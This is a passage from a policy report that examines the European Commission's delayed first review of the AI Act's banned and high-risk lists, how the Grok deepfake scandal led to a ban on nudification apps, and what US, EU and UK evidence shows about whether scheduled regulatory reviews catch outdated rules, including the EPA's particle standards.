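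In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026), who works on AI standards, criticizes the decision to keep monitoring. Smith argues that these chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and are still entirely outside the high-risk category. "Entirely" is an overstatement because there is an exception for emotion recognition, but the criticism holds for ordinary chatbots that offer emotional support and make no medical claims.

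### Where the ban on "nudification" apps came from

The dates alone rule out the published review as the cause of the ban:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | Most governments consulted see no need for new bans |
| June and July 2025 | Several respondents to the consultation raise AI-generated nude images |
| August 2025 | The Commission misses the deadline for its review |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus without a ban |
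| Late December 2025 | xAI adds an image-editing feature to Grok, and the scandal begins |
| 15 January 2026 | News breaks that 57 members of the European Parliament want a ban under the AI Act |
| 10 March 2026 | News breaks that member states have added a ban to their draft position |
| 11 March 2026 | Political groups in Parliament agree to include a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach political agreement |
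| 20 May 2026 | The Commission issues its review |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the law |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the final regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Within days of the update, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the nonprofit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January alone. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation of X, opened on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

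That law let the Commission examine how X had managed the risks of Grok, but it did not ban the software. Some members of Parliament wanted the AI Act to do so. The idea had little support at first, and Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the lead negotiators left it out of their first draft. A ban also fitted poorly into a bill meant to simplify rules. *EU lawmakers divided on how to curb sexual deepfakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the bill's limited scope was a legal difficulty in the governments' talks.

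The governments pressing for a ban had leverage, however, because the Commission and many companies wanted the rest of the Omnibus quickly. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the Omnibus, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, and the other governments agreed to add the ban at the last minute. The Council otherwise largely kept the Commission's proposal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 7 May, after nine hours of negotiation, Parliament and the Council reached a deal that included the ban, which Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal".

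#### Whether the review helped

The Commission's unpublished work may have helped a little. In March 2026 it told members of Parliament that it had examined whether the AI Act banned such systems and had concluded that it did not (The Irish Times, *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law*, 2026). The review later reached the same conclusion. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reports the Commission's view of the law together with its plan to finish the review in April.

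The Next Web probably overstates this admission's influence when it credits it with creating the political momentum for the ban, because the admission became public on 11 March, a day after news that governments had added the ban to their draft. The admission did remove one argument against legislating, that the Act might already cover the problem.

The Commission's position had been ambiguous. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks* reports that its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament in January that the Commission was considering an explicit ban. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that she said in a later written answer that existing laws were sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance. The statements are compatible, but the second gave legislators little reason to hurry.

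The official documents don't connect the review to the ban either. The regulation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, cites the duty to review Article 5 but none of the review's findings. The Commission's review mentions neither Grok nor the agreement of 7 May, and a footnote describes the Omnibus as still "under negotiation". The Portuguese government's summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), is therefore wrong to state that the report refers to the agreement.

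The final ban is also narrower than the class of systems the Commission had identified, which included any system "capable" of making such images, as many general image generators are. Under the regulation, a provider breaks the law only if the system is meant for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they use a system for that purpose. Legislators set these limits without help from the review. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports.

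The review might have mattered more if it had been on time. The incident data ended in May 2025 and the consultation closed that July, so by August 2025 the Commission already had the evidence it later relied on. If it had published the finding then, legislators would have known about the gap more than three months before the Omnibus and four months before the Grok scandal.

They might still have done nothing. In *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, Andrews quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, as recalling that member states regarded bans as "almost toxic" and that only "a massive cross-country scandal" would have made them consider this one. The Commission may also have given intimate images so much weight only because of the scandal, since it finished the review afterward.

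### What the review could not see

When the Commission published its review, its incident data were 354 days old and its public consultation data were about ten months old. The Grok scandal and the release of much more capable models happened in the meantime. The Commission updated some of the legal background, citing documents from November 2025, but did not extend the incident analysis beyond May. Its answer on malware therefore leaves out incidents from the following year, when AI became far better at hacking.

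The Commission also postponed considering new high-risk areas, saying that their review is not due until August 2028. It could review them before that deadline, and it acknowledged, when discussing access to essential services, that future evidence might justify changing an area's heading.

The review also excluded general-purpose models, because the yearly duty covers only the two lists. None of the six groups of incidents was for problems with the Act's separate duties for developers of these models, so the Commission had to put any incident that showed a weakness in those duties under another heading or treat it as outside the review. A new ban could address Grok's images because they were treated as a problem of AI systems and their uses.

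Risks that had not yet caused harm received the least attention. The Commission removed hypothetical incidents before the detailed analysis, although Article 7 requires it to consider both actual and potential harm. This kept speculation out of this part of the review, but it also excluded plausible dangers that had not yet harmed or nearly harmed anyone.

#### The proposal on livestock farming

One or more respondents suggested adding certain AI systems used in livestock farming to the high-risk list. The Commission mentions the idea only in a footnote, as an example of uses that did not pose a risk equivalent to those already listed. It does not describe the systems or the harm that respondents had in mind.

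The test covers only harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a system let a farm keep more animals in worse conditions without affecting workers or consumers, the harm to the animals would not count, however many there were. Farming is also not one of the eight areas, so the proposal would probably have failed even if the systems had endangered people.

The Commission applied the law as written, and legislators may have had good reasons to leave animals to other rules. But "not an equivalent risk" suggests that someone weighed the harm and found it small. If the concern was animal welfare, it would have been more accurate to write that the test does not consider it and to name any EU law that does.

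#### The Commission's explanation for the thin evidence

The Commission acknowledged that it had little to work with. When it reported, the bans had applied for 15 months, but the rules for enforcing them would not start until August 2026, and many national authorities did not exist yet. The high-risk rules did not apply yet, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems they cover. It wrote that it could evaluate the bans more substantially only after they had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge.

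That explains why the Commission said little in the review about whether the rules work, but it could still have said more about what they leave out. It found the gap on intimate images by comparing reported harm with the text of the law, without any enforcement cases, and could have examined incidents from late 2025 in the same way. The Commission notes in its introduction to the review that the Act provides for monitoring and revision even before particular rules apply.

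The Commission could also give the same reason for leaving the high-risk list unchanged in its next two annual reviews, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027.

### The second review

The Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings once they were final. If the yearly deadline falls in August, as it did for the first review, the second review was due less than three months after the first came out. The Commission does not appear to have published a second report by early December 2026.

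To prepare for the second review, the Commission planned to coordinate monitoring by the AI Office and national authorities, especially of the topics it had already flagged. It also promised to look for new risks and for changes in how people use AI. The second review will be the first that can cover incidents after May 2025 and the first with any evidence from enforcement of the bans.

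## Do required reviews of regulation take place and lead to changes?

The Commission's first review of the AI Act came out late and led to no changes in either of the lists it covered. Auditors and researchers in the United States, the EU and the UK have found that many required reviews in other fields start late or never start, and the best US data show that a review required by law most often leaves the rule unchanged. None of these studies compares reviews of similar rules, so they can't establish that required reviews are bad at finding outdated rules, even though the record makes the reviews look that way.

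### Whether the reviews happen

Other EU laws offer the closest comparison with the AI Act. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, from 2018, covers four of the Commission's departments. Of 34 laws adopted in their fields between mid-2014 and the end of 2016, 32 had a review clause. But the Commission finished 69 of 85 reviews late, by just over a year on average, and by more than 16 months for the fuller kinds of evaluation. A nine-month delay for the AI Act is therefore unremarkable. Member states caused some of the delay by applying the laws or sending in data late, though the Commission rarely explained this to the Parliament and the Council.

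Review clauses probably lead to more evaluations of existing laws. In *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016) built two datasets of the European Commission's evaluations. They found patchy coverage with no clear upward trend, and the Commission evaluated laws mainly because it was legally required to. They note that it may have reasons to avoid evaluations, since the results can lead to changes it doesn't want.

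The OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review* (2025) reports that only about a quarter of EU member states systematically require evaluation of all rules or all major ones. Almost all had evaluated some regulation in the previous five years, but the trigger they reported most often was an ad hoc political decision.

#### The British backlog

Since 2015, UK departments have generally had to put a review clause in new secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under an Act of Parliament. They must complete the review within five years. In April 2025, 85 reviews were overdue, more than 40% of them on Department for Transport measures, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The committee, the government's independent adviser on regulation, began naming the departments with the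 most overdue reviews in April, and the backlog fell to 47 by December.

Progress then stopped. *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026) still counted 47 overdue reviews in May 2026, partly because more had become overdue. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, had promised to clear its backlog by April but still had four. Another of its overdue reviews had left the list only because of new legislation, so a backlog can shrink without anyone completing a review. In late November the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) still reported that departments were failing to meet their legal duty.

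Outside pressure may explain the largest improvement. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* describes research by the Office for Environmental Protection, an official watchdog, on the environment department, Defra. Of Defra's 56 required reviews, seven weren't due yet and the other 49 were all late or missing. The Regulatory Policy Committee's chair, Gibson (2023), publicly welcomed the criticism that March. Defra had published one review in 2022. It published 25 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, according to Beyond the Vote's (2025) summary of a letter from Defra's most senior official. Defra may have had other reasons to speed up, and these counts don't show how thorough the reviews were.

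#### How US agencies avoided a review duty

Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review certain rules within ten years of issuing them. It covers rules with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, from 2008, compares two numbers in the government's twice-yearly agenda of rulemaking: the planned actions that agencies expected to have such an impact, and the Section 610 reviews they announced. The agenda for June 2004 included these figures:

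| Agency | Planned actions with a significant impact on small entities | Section 610 reviews announced |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission | 110 | 2 |
| Department of Commerce | 97 | 0 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 65 | 1 |
| Department of Agriculture | 33 | 7 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 24 | 0 |
| All agencies | 416 | 35 |

The December agenda listed 31 reviews, all but four of which had already appeared in the June one. The Congressional Research Service concluded that agencies were reviewing less than 10% of their rules that affect small entities. The estimate is rough because it compares reviews of old rules with plans for new ones.

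Agencies avoided many reviews by interpreting the law narrowly. Some set a high bar for a "significant" impact. Others argued that the burden came from the statute behind a rule or from the states that applied it. Officials also pointed out that if an amendment restarted the ten-year review period, an agency could avoid review indefinitely by amending each rule once a decade. In 1992 the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 departments and agencies what they had done about Section 610. Of the 55 that replied, only 13 had published the review plan that the law required, and the Small Business Administration could not compel the rest to comply.

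AI review clauses make this kind of avoidance harder because they specify the law, or the definitions, that the reviewer must examine. California's technology department, for example, can't decide that SB 53 is too minor to review, though it could still review the law late or superficially.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 US federal initiatives for revisiting existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Six were agency policy statements that promised reviews every two, three or five years. The researchers couldn't confirm that any of the six had been put into practice, but their search was informal and may have missed some reviews.

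### What happens after a review

The most detailed US evidence on results comes from GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covers nine agencies that issued almost 60% of final federal rules from 2001 through 2006. The agencies reported completing more than 1,300 reviews. At least 494 were mandatory (required by a statute, executive order or similar directive), and 406 of those belonged to a single ten-year program at the Department of Transportation. The number of reviews is a poor measure of effort, because one review might cover a rule on rearview mirrors and another might cover 131 regulations.

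Agencies most often decided to change nothing after a mandatory review, though GAO gave no overall percentage. At the Small Business Administration and the Labor Department's employee benefits agency, no Section 610 review led to a change. Officials across the agencies said that reviews they had chosen to do themselves more often led to action. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed 64 modifications to existing rules in the government's December 2006 agenda, and 63 of them resulted from the agency's own discretion rather than a mandatory review.

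One exception was a 1996 law that requires federal bank regulators to look every ten years for outdated, unnecessary or unduly burdensome requirements, in statutes as well as in their own rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, attributed at least four changes in its rules to reviews under this law. It and other regulators also sent Congress more than 180 proposals for legislation, and Congress responded with an act that reduced burdens in nine areas. GAO didn't test why this review produced so much more than the others. One likely reason is that the law required reviewers to search for outdated requirements and let them look beyond their own rules. Another is that banks had a strong interest in lighter regulation and could tell the reviewers what they wanted changed.

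A review by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found that nobody had ever used one of its rules. The rule, issued in 1988, set a standard for mechanical presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the danger zone is clear. It required a third party approved by OSHA to validate each system at installation and every year after that. No organization ever sought the approval, so no company could use the technology legally. Accident and enforcement data were unlikely to expose the problem because the presses were not in use. In 2007, OSHA was exploring a version of the rule that companies could follow.

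#### A program with a much higher rate of change

Executive orders from 2011 and 2012 required executive agencies to plan reviews of their significant rules, in line with their resources and priorities. According to GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), 22 agencies planned more than 650 analyses and had completed and acted on 246 by the end of August 2013. More than 90% of those 246 led the agency to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text.

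That percentage leaves out most of the planned analyses. GAO counted an analysis only after the agency had taken a final action, which could be a decision to do nothing, and excluded those that had reached only a proposed rule. By the cutoff date, roughly a third of all the planned analyses had led to changed text. Some of the changes were small. Agencies described 93 of the 246 as clarifications or administrative changes, sometimes alongside other benefits, and estimated savings for only 38. GAO relied on the agencies' descriptions of the outcomes without checking them.

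#### Findings that nobody used

In the EU, reviewers usually state what should happen next, but legislators seldom respond quickly. The European Court of Auditors found clear conclusions or next steps in 79 of 88 completed reviews. Of 77 reports that the Commission sent to legislators, the Parliament reacted to 17 within six months and the Council to 27. Some of the other reports may have influenced debates later.

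A review can also inform the Commission's next proposal. *Towards a Regulatory Cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2017) describes two links between impact assessments, which forecast the effects of a proposed law, and evaluations of laws already in force. An evaluation can check whether the earlier forecasts came true and recommend amendments to consider in the next impact assessment.

Reviewers seldom check the original forecasts of a regulation's effects. In the nine US agencies, GAO identified only two reviews in six years that focused on validating the original estimates of costs and benefits, and the OECD reports that most EU governments don't systematically compare predicted effects with actual ones. Checking forecasts matters for AI rules because the forecasts include technical assumptions that may stop being true within months.

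The Commission has done better at carrying findings into new proposals. Even so, the European Court of Auditors found that 6 of 29 impact assessments mentioned no earlier review, for no apparent reason. One of the six was for a new law on vehicle emissions. Two months before it was published, in November 2013, a Commission review of the rules for approving motor vehicles had acknowledged that the official test might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could pollute more than the limits allowed. The impact assessment did not take this finding into account. In September 2015 the "Dieselgate" scandal broke, over diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in tests.

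The 2013 reviewers had found reason to doubt that the test predicts emissions on the road, but the officials preparing the next law didn't act on this finding. The reviewers had not uncovered deliberate cheating, and a better impact assessment might not have prevented the scandal. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* criticises similar inaction by British departments, saying that reviews too often find a rule working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes".

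### Why a low rate of change is weak evidence

GAO's plausible explanation for its 2007 results is that agencies can start a discretionary review when an issue emerges, while a mandatory one has to wait for its scheduled date. The figures don't necessarily show that agencies find more outdated rules by choosing what to review, because discretionary reviews usually start from a known problem. Petitions, in which companies or members of the public ask for a change or an exemption, were a major reason for reviews at almost all nine agencies.

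If agencies change only rules that have a problem, the share of reviews that end in a change is

*p* × *d* × *a*

where *p* is the share of the reviewed rules that have a problem, *d* is the probability that reviewers detect it, and *a* is the probability that the agency then acts. Only *d* measures how good a review is at finding problems. A comparison of two kinds of review reveals a difference in *d* only if *p* and *a* are about the same for both, and choosing rules that people have complained about raises *p*.

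Suppose an agency has 100 rules, 10 of them outdated. It reviews 10 rules because of complaints and the other 90 on a schedule:

| | Reviews after complaints | Scheduled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules reviewed | 10 | 90 |
| Outdated rules among them | 8 | 2 |
| Outdated rules found and changed | 8 | 2 |
| Share of reviews that led to a change | 80% | About 2% |

The percentage alone can't distinguish an excellent scheduled review from a very poor one. The scheduled reviews found every outdated rule, including two that nobody had complained about, although a rate of about 2% makes them look almost useless. The rate would have been about the same if 20 of the 90 rules had been outdated and reviewers had missed 18 of them.

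Poor records also make the comparison less reliable. Agencies told GAO that they often didn't report discretionary reviews that changed nothing, so the reported ones overstate how often such reviews lead to changes. The EPA figure is a share of changes, not of reviews, so it can't show how often either kind of review leads to changes. The EPA reported only six discretionary reviews in six years, apart from 116 responses to public nominations that the White House budget office had collected. Many of the 63 changes probably came from ordinary rulemaking or unrecorded reviews.

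The program that began in 2011 was also mandatory for executive agencies, yet most of the completed analyses led to changes. The main difference from Section 610 was that agencies could choose which rules to examine. This suggests that the choice of rules affects how often reviews lead to changes more than the legal duty does, though the two GAO studies also counted results differently.

#### What "no change" can mean

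A decision to leave a rule alone may be correct. Officials at several agencies told GAO that such decisions were useful because they confirmed that a rule was working. An agency that examines all its rules should expect to leave most of them unchanged, unless it has been writing bad rules or the field is changing very quickly.

A review may lead to no changes because the agency has already fixed the rule. The Department of Agriculture's marketing service completed 11 Section 610 reviews and changed nothing. In nine of them, it explained that it had modified the rules "numerous times" before the ten-year review. Officials might make some early fixes because they know a review is coming, but these would be recorded in the statistics as discretionary changes. GAO did not investigate whether this happens.

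Some reviews may have led to no changes because the agency didn't examine the rule closely. Section 610 lists five factors for reviewers to consider, including how far technology and economic conditions have changed. One agency relied on public comments alone, received none, and concluded that the rule needed no changes. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it does no further analysis in a Section 610 review if the public doesn't comment. By contrast, an agency that assessed all five factors itself found changes it would have missed by relying on any one of them. These examples come from a small sample, so they can't show how common superficial reviews were.

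Lack of money and data makes superficial reviews more likely. All nine agencies called shortages of time and staff their most serious obstacle, and officials at several said that reviews were the first thing they cut when budgets fell short. Most also lacked data from before a rule took effect, so they couldn't measure what it had achieved. The European Court of Auditors found that reviewers acknowledged limits in their data in two thirds of 80 completed EU reviews. Only a little more than half of the reviews fully described how the reviewers had collected and analyzed the data.

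An agency could make its "no change" decisions easier to judge by recording what evidence its reviewers examined, when it last amended the rule, and what finding would have led to a different decision. It could also give a random sample of the rules it left unchanged to a second team that doesn't know the first team's reasons. If the second team found serious problems in many of them, that would show the original reviews had missed problems. None of these studies included a second review of this kind, so they don't estimate how many outdated rules scheduled reviews overlook.

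#### Problems that nobody reports

Even if discretionary reviews were better at solving known problems, they would still depend on somebody raising those problems. Companies have good reason to petition against a rule that costs them money, but much less reason to point out that a rule is too weak or fails to cover them. Public-interest groups can petition too, but only about problems they know of. The best argument for scheduled reviews is that they can reach rules that generate no complaints. How often reviews lead to changes doesn't measure how well they do this.

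### Reviews that come with new evidence

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation, a higher standard than whether a review takes place. It combines a prior commitment to re-evaluate a rule with a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the re-evaluation. They first dropped more than half of the 32 initiatives, either because they couldn't confirm that agencies had carried them out or because the initiatives had led only to minor procedural changes. They then dropped programs in which agencies had changed or removed rules without trying to learn what the rules had achieved, or had studied their rules without acting on the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past safety rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

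Five of the 32 programs met the standard, covering air-quality standards, aviation safety, the safety of drugs already on the market, and nutritional guidelines for people and for animals. The researchers hadn't drawn the list at random, and it included one-time campaigns and government-wide orders, so five out of 32 isn't a success rate for scheduled reviews. It does show that the combination is rare but workable, even where the stakes are high. The aviation program has no fixed review dates. Investigators stand ready to examine every civil aviation accident, and they also study near misses.

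The researchers found that pressure for these arrangements came from outside the regulatory agencies, as when Congress imposed the reviews of air-quality standards. Agencies have reasons to resist, because officials worry that companies won't take a rule seriously if it might soon change, that reversing a decision looks weak, and that reviews use up money they need for new rules. Companies that dislike a rule may still prefer it to one that keeps changing, and public-interest groups may fear that they can't afford to fight the same battle every few years.

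The argument for planned adaptation is mainly about incentives. McCray and colleagues argue that if everyone treats a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether its assumptions were right. A firm commitment to review the rule gives officials and funders a reason to produce evidence in time. By this standard, a review clause needs to be accompanied by work to produce that evidence. In its first review of the AI Act, for example, the Commission took its evidence of harm mainly from an existing database of news reports.

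The research also needs steady funding. Until 1995, US scientists updated the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. Since then, according to McCray and colleagues, updates have taken place only when there were enough sponsors for each one, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies.

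## When have scheduled reviews caught outdated technology rules?

The best-documented success is the US limit on particles in the air. Since 1980 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review this limit every five years. EPA was usually late and sometimes finished only because a court ordered it to. Even so, its reviews twice led it to change which particles the limit covers, after scientists found that smaller particles did more of the harm.

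Five other American cases help show how much of that success came from having a schedule. Nutrition guidelines and limits on cars' fuel use also had planned reviews. Trans fats in food and a laboratory test for mad cow disease did not, and in aviation the government relies on investigators who respond to accidents. For each case, the questions are what had to be reviewed and when, whether the review happened on time, whether it found the rule outdated, and how long any change took.

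### Particle limits

Congress added the review clause to the Clean Air Act in 1977, as a last-minute detail in reconciling the House and Senate bills, according to McCray and colleagues. By the end of 1980, and every five years after that, EPA's administrator must complete a "thorough review" of the standards for six common pollutants and the scientific findings behind them, and make any appropriate revisions. The federal appeals court ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) quotes the clause in full.

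A review has four main steps:

1. EPA scientists summarize the research on a pollutant's effects.
2. An independent committee of experts checks the summary and recommends any changes to the standard. By law its advice is due about a year before EPA's own deadline.
3. EPA's policy staff consider whether the science supports a different limit.
4. EPA's head decides. If the decision differs in any important respect from the committee's advice, EPA must publish its reasons.

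The main limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the courts do not let EPA weigh the cost of meeting them. Reviewers therefore only have to decide whether the limits provide that protection, and new research can change the answer.

EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* gives the dates and limits below. PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometers across, and PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5. The limits are yearly averages in micrograms per cubic meter of air, and limits on different measures aren't comparable.

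| Decision published | What EPA decided | Time since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 1971 | First standard: total suspended particles, limit of 75 | – |
| July 1987 | New measure: PM10, limit of 50 | 16 years |
| July 1997 | Added a measure: PM2.5, limit of 15 | 10 years |
| October 2006 | Kept the yearly PM2.5 limit; cut the 24-hour limit from 65 to 35 | 9 years |
| January 2013 | Cut the yearly PM2.5 limit to 12 | 6 years |
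| December 2020 | No change | 8 years |
| March 2024 | Cut the yearly PM2.5 limit to 9, in an early revision | 3 years |

#### Changing the measure

At first, policymakers worried mainly about visible black smoke, and total suspended particles seemed a reasonable way to measure it. Researchers then found that smaller particles had the strongest association with illness and death. In 1987 EPA switched to measuring particles small enough to inhale, about a quarter the size of a grain of table salt. Ten years later it set separate limits on fine particles (PM2.5) because, according to EPA's *PM Standards*, researchers had linked them to hospital admissions and premature death among people with heart and lung disease.

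Harvard's Six Cities study was one influential source of evidence. The researchers followed more than 8,000 people and, after adjusting for age, smoking, education, exposure at work and other factors, found higher death rates in the cities with higher levels of fine particles (Oye, 2016, *Lessons of the Past*, conference slides).

EPA questioned the measure itself, unlike the officials who kept raising the export limits on computers. One likely reason is that the clause requires EPA to review the science as well as the limit, so its staff had to read studies that cast doubt on the measure.

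Nobody can know whether EPA would have made these changes without the clause. McCray and colleagues leave open whether the agency would have redefined the problem as readily or as quickly. The history of the 1997 decision suggests that the agency would have taken longer.

#### Missed deadlines and lawsuits

By the end of 2020, nine of the clause's deadlines had arrived, and EPA had completed five reviews of the particle standards. The delays began with the first deadline, in 1980. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA had met it for only one of its standards, had finished two more reviews about four years late, and expected to finish the remaining three in 1989. GAO attributed the delays to slow internal and external reviews, managers who waited for new studies or for a second look at old ones, and frequent changes in EPA's leadership.

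Waiting for better evidence can be sensible, but in a field where researchers publish constantly, another study is always coming. An enforceable deadline makes officials decide with the evidence they have.

Citizens can sue EPA when it misses a Clean Air Act deadline, and EPA sometimes settles by agreeing to a new date. The American Lung Association sued over the particle standards. In October 1994, more than seven years after the PM10 decision, a federal court ordered EPA to finish its review by 31 January 1997 (Environmental Law Reporter, *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner*, 1994). That review led to the most important change in the rule's history, the first PM2.5 limits, which EPA published in July 1997.

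The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015) attributes the 2013 revision partly to a court order and a consent agreement. *NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that EPA has often fallen behind the five-year schedule and that citizens frequently sue to enforce it.

GAO has reported concerns that the public has no part in negotiating settlements of these lawsuits and that the settlements affect which rules EPA works on first. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be shorter than necessary, given the pace of the science and the care the reviews take. If so, some of the delay did little harm.

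#### Research aimed at the next review

Congress gave EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested. With guidance from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, EPA spent it on a ten-year program meant to answer open questions before the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues consider this the most complete example of planned adaptation they found. The program began in 1998, after the switch to PM2.5, so it can help explain only the later revisions.

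IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report on the subject, is less favorable. It calls the air-quality standards perhaps the best example of mandatory review, but says that the push for research is often the weaker part of such systems, even at EPA. Both judgments can be right if particles were the exception among the six pollutants. In 1986, GAO found that EPA knew of open scientific questions about all six standards but had not systematically matched them with its research.

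Particles may have received this money because controlling them brings such large benefits. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that Clean Air Act rules account for about three quarters of the measured benefits of US regulation, and particle controls for about 90% of those. Together, the estimates imply that particle controls produce roughly two thirds of the total, so few other rules of any kind could justify the same effort.

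A review also updates only the rule it covers. Sulfur dioxide from power plants forms fine particles, so evidence that these particles are harmful was also a reason to cut sulfur further. Oye notes that the health benefits of cutting sulfur were recognized in the early 1990s, while the expected cost fell from about $550 a ton in 1990 to $250 in 2005. Oye estimates that by 2010 the cuts already required would bring benefits worth 40 times their cost. Yet EPA was only then introducing further large cuts, which Oye calls a late adaptation.

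#### One limit, two answers

In 2020 the committee of experts disagreed about whether the PM2.5 limit of 12 was still adequate. Members who wanted to keep it stressed the uncertainty in the evidence. The others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air was cleaner than the limit required. The EPA administrator sided with the first group, noting that the average pollution level across the main studies was 13.5, above the limit.

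That average is a weak argument for keeping the limit, because some of the studies still found an association after the researchers excluded everyone whose estimated exposure was above 12. EPA had also sped up its reviews while disbanding a specialist panel that had historically advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

After the presidency changed in 2021, EPA decided to reconsider the limit without waiting for the next deadline. It added studies published after the cutoff for its previous scientific assessment, and this time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, a minority preferred 10 to 11, and EPA chose 9. The process took 33 months, from the announcement in June 2021 to the final rule in March 2024.

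EPA's head appoints the committee, and the new head had replaced its members in 2021, so new evidence can't fully explain the different result. Independent advice made the disagreement visible and obliged EPA to answer it, but it didn't remove politics from the decision. The committee and EPA had also disagreed at the time of the 2006 review, when the committee was "sharply critical" of several EPA decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

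The change of president in 2025 led to another reversal. EPA first told the court that it planned a new rule to replace the limit of 9. In November it instead asked the court to strike the limit down, arguing that even an early revision requires a "thorough review". *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as a way to avoid the public process for changing a rule. The court refused in June 2026. It called the duty to review standards every five years "an action-forcing device" that keeps them from falling too far behind the science, and held that requiring early revisions to be equally thorough would stop EPA from responding promptly.

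The US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling, according to *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026). EPA has also been slow to apply the new limit. A court gave the agency until 6 February 2027, almost three years after it changed the limit, to identify the areas that exceed it, according to a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group (*Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026).

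### Nutrition guidelines

A board of university scientists at the National Academies ran the regular updates of US nutrition guidelines, which lapsed after their core funding ended in 1995. Government agencies paid for the work but could not choose the scientists or approve drafts, so the updates were well protected from political pressure. The new values were then used on food labels and in official dietary advice.

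The five-year schedule was only a custom. McCray and colleagues mention no law requiring it, so when the updates lapsed, there was probably no deadline to enforce in court, unlike with the air-quality standards.

A related program covers about 30 species of farm animals, pets and laboratory animals, and state governments use its findings in their animal feed rules. Technology does make these guidelines outdated, because breeders keep changing the animals. A chicken bred to grow faster may need different food from the chickens originally studied. The National Academies reassessed the guidelines for horses twice between 1980 and 2009, and those for dogs three times between 1970 and 2009. Those are long intervals for animals that breeders were changing quickly, and funding for this program had also declined.

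The nutrition programs show that scientists can regularly review a set of standards for decades. But McCray and colleagues don't report how many of the old values turned out to be wrong, so the particle limits are stronger evidence that such reviews catch serious errors.

### Car standards

In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for new cars through 2025 and planned a single mid-term review of the targets for 2022 to 2025.

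One assumption behind the targets failed well before then. Officials had expected fuel to stay expensive, so that efficient cars would save drivers a lot of money, but by 2016 oil was much cheaper than expected. The policy researcher John Graham told the IRGC conference that this put the original cost-benefit case at risk and that the review might be politically difficult.

In January 2017, EPA decided to keep its greenhouse gas standards for cars and light trucks from model years 2022 to 2025. In April 2018, under a new president, it concluded that the standards were too strict, and in 2020 the government replaced them with weaker ones. A late review doesn't explain the reversal, because EPA made its first decision more than a year before the deadline.

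Car technology can't have changed enough in 15 months to explain the opposite conclusions. Officials had to weigh fuel prices, safety, climate damage and manufacturers' costs, and people with different priorities can reach different conclusions. The particle reviews also depended on who was in office, but the law barred officials from considering costs, so they had less to disagree about.

### Cases without a scheduled review

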